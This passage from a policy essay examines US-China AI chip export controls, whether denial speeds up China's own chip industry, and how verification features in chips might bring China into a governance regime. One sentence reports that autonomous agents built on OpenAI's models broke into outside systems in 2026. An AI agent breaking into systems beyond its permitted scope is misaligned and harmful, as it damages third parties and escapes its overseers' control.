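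Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These topics are closer to what the nuclear suppliers did, because the US and Chinese governments would both be trying to keep something away from third parties, and neither would have to give up its own AI programme. They could begin with common rules on who may buy or rent large numbers of chips in other countries.

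Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. He wanted them to share good practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, he instead announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump said he and Xi had agreed to create some shared safety mechanisms but did not describe them. It isn't clear whether officials also held the formal round of talks planned for November.

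Neither government has made chips part of this cooperation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. Chris McGuire, who worked on China at the National Security Council, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. A government in that position has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the other side's lead.

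Still, the Commerce Department published its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The two presidents met as planned and promised more cooperation on AI. A government can apparently deny a rival technology while negotiating with it, at least for a while, as happened with the Soviet Union. Beijing may have had a tactical reason for staying friendly. An economist quoted by NDTV called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further controls, since other members of his administration were driving the latest ones.

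### Does denial build its own competitor?

A government that expects to lose its foreign suppliers has a strong reason to replace them. If an embargo leads China to build a chip industry that it would otherwise have neglected, the regime will have created a supplier outside its control. The new factories would remain even if the embargo were later lifted, and they could also sell to third countries. The Soviet Union never became that kind of supplier. Galeev and Sastry found that Soviet computers rarely crossed borders even within the Eastern bloc.

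Lind and Mastanduno take this possibility seriously because Chinese firms absorb foreign technology much better than Soviet firms did. A Chinese manager who ignores a new machine may lose customers to a competitor, a risk Soviet managers rarely faced. China now accounts for about 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and supplies about 80 per cent of the world's lithium-ion batteries.

China can also hire experts of a kind the Soviet Union rarely could. It has recruited specialists from ASML and from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced AI chips, and graduates of leading universities around the world. Galeev and Sastry describe the Soviet Union's few such recruits, including the American engineers Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, as rare exceptions. Experienced engineers are especially valuable to a factory that can't call the manufacturer when a machine breaks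 down.

China has some of the Soviet Union's problems. Companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently, much as Soviet agencies bid against one another for the same IBM computer. Chinese policymakers are trying to coordinate provincial governments through a "unified national market". This may help, but the need for it shows that access to chips doesn't guarantee good use of them.

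The best-known Chinese successes are weaker evidence for the acceleration argument than they appear. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China by SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker. SMIC could not buy ASML's best lithography machines, so it bought more of the less advanced ones and used those instead. The phone therefore showed what Chinese engineers could do with imported equipment that the controls had missed or allowed, not that they could replace that equipment.

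DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, surprised investors in January 2025 with a model that rivalled American ones but needed far fewer and less advanced chips to train. The shortage of chips probably encouraged its engineers to write efficient software. But efficient software doesn't create a chip industry, and American companies can learn the same techniques and run them on more chips. One expert cited by Lind and Mastanduno estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's restricted H800 chips to do the work of 1,000 H100s.

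China also sought technological self-reliance, including a chip industry of its own, well before the chip controls. During its economic rise, it required many foreign investors to hand over technology, and it built its solar industry with government incentives, Australian expertise and Californian venture capital. It founded its national chip investment fund, the "Big Fund", in 2014, five years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List and eight years before the broad controls of October 2022.

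The controls do seem to have made Chinese firms pursue that aim more urgently. Huawei has built a research centre with 30,000 employees to develop chipmaking equipment, and the latest phase of the Big Fund concentrates on lithography machines and chip-design software, both of which the United States and its allies restrict. Before the controls, a Chinese chipmaker would usually have preferred a proven ASML machine to an experimental Chinese one, but a chipmaker that is denied the ASML machine has a reason to buy the Chinese one.

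The H200 offers a partial test. If denial were the main reason for China's effort, permission to buy good foreign chips should have weakened it. Yet in November 2026 Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own "chip stack", which he thought was many years behind. This suggests that Washington can't end the effort just by allowing more chip sales. Denial may still have mattered, because a Chinese company that has lost its supplier once may refuse to depend on the same country again. Beijing may also be discouraging purchases that companies would like to make.

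Even if denial does speed up China's industry, China would have to grow much faster to end up with more computing power than it would have had without the controls. Suppose that controls leave it with A when it would otherwise have had U, and that its computing power then grows by a factor of h each year instead of g. It catches up with the uncontrolled path when A × hᵗ equals U × gᵗ, so:

years to catch up = ln(U/A) / ln(h/g)

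The table uses the earlier illustration, in which controls leave China with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and computing power would grow 2.5-fold a year without controls.

| Yearly growth under controls | Years until China catches up with the uncontrolled path |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Never |
| 2.75-fold | 14.5 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 4.1 |
| 4-fold | 2.9 |

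A small acceleration would take more than a decade to cancel the loss, while a large one could do so within a few years. No large acceleration was visible by the end of 2025, when Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power was still falling. But new chip factories take years to build, and the table covers only quantity. A regime can largely ignore this effect if it expects to need its leverage for two or three years, but not if it expects to deny chips for fifteen.

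### China as target and as future member

CoCom could keep machines out of the Soviet Union without Soviet consent. A regime that verifies how people use AI is different, because a country outside it could do exactly what the members have promised not to do. On the earlier estimates, China had enough chips at the end of 2025 for eleven simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. A Western group could inspect every chip in its own territory and still not know whether anyone had exceeded an agreed limit.

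The argument for starting small therefore fits denial much better than verification. The group in the five-state example could do useful work without the most reluctant state, but for verification that state's membership may matter most. Members could still test their inspection methods on one another and show that they work, which would leave China with fewer technical reasons to refuse. But they would be unlikely to accept strict limits on their own companies for long if China faced none.

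One way to attract China would be to offer it chips in return for inspection, much as the nuclear suppliers offered reactors. The few orders for H200s suggest that Beijing would no longer see them as much of a concession. It might value Blackwell chips more, but those are the ones American officials least want to sell. The offer will also lose value as Chinese chips improve. Washington has time if Bessent is right that Chinese chips are many years behind, but if he is wrong, a long embargo could outlast the period when the offer is most attractive.

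Equal treatment may matter more to Beijing than access to chips. The nuclear suppliers exempted states that already had nuclear weapons, but China would hardly accept inspectors in its data centres while American ones stayed closed to them. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, and China has sponsored General Assembly resolutions attacking export controls as barriers to peaceful technology. It would probably join a body it had helped design more readily than one that an anti-China coalition had later opened to it. Equal treatment would also require American companies to reveal something, and they may resist as strongly as Beijing.

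China could also join because it fears the same accidents. In 2026 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into outside systems, and a similar incident could hit a Chinese hospital or power grid. The agreement on military AI suggests the two governments can recognise a common danger while they compete. But so far they have agreed only on general principles and notification, which require them to give up little.

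In 1991 a panel of the US National Academies proposed shifting from denial to verification by letting CoCom's old targets buy more goods if they accepted conditions on their use and let the sellers check. The panel thought some items would be too risky to sell at first, but expected to adjust that judgement as buyers proved reliable and politics changed. It thought the checks need not be adversarial. A similar scheme could let China buy better chips in stages. However, the panel was writing as the Soviet threat receded, whereas China is becoming a stronger competitor.

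Chips with built-in verification features could help or hinder this. If Western engineers develop a reliable mechanism and publish the design, China could examine it and build it into its own chips. Both sides would then have a common way to check each other, without having to invent one during a crisis. Galeev and Sastry also mention a proposal by Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird for a registry of where exported AI chips are. Members could at least use it to see which of their own chips a later agreement had to cover.

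But the first mechanisms in wide use will probably enforce the embargo, like Nvidia's tracking software and the location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act. Beijing is already suspicious of such features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether a feature that reports a chip's location to Washington might later be used to disable the chip.

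Whether China could accept such a mechanism would therefore depend partly on who controls it. Nuclear inspectors work for an international agency, and the country that sold the reactor gets no private access to it. A chip mechanism that China might adopt would need a similar separation from the country selling the chips. It could report only the facts both sides had agreed to share and leave out any remote switch, and Chinese engineers would need to be able to confirm this themselves. These requirements conflict with what the embargo's enforcers want, because a secret or remotely controlled feature is harder for smugglers to defeat. If the United States puts that kind of feature in its chips first, it will catch more smugglers but may have to design a second mechanism before it can ask China to join.
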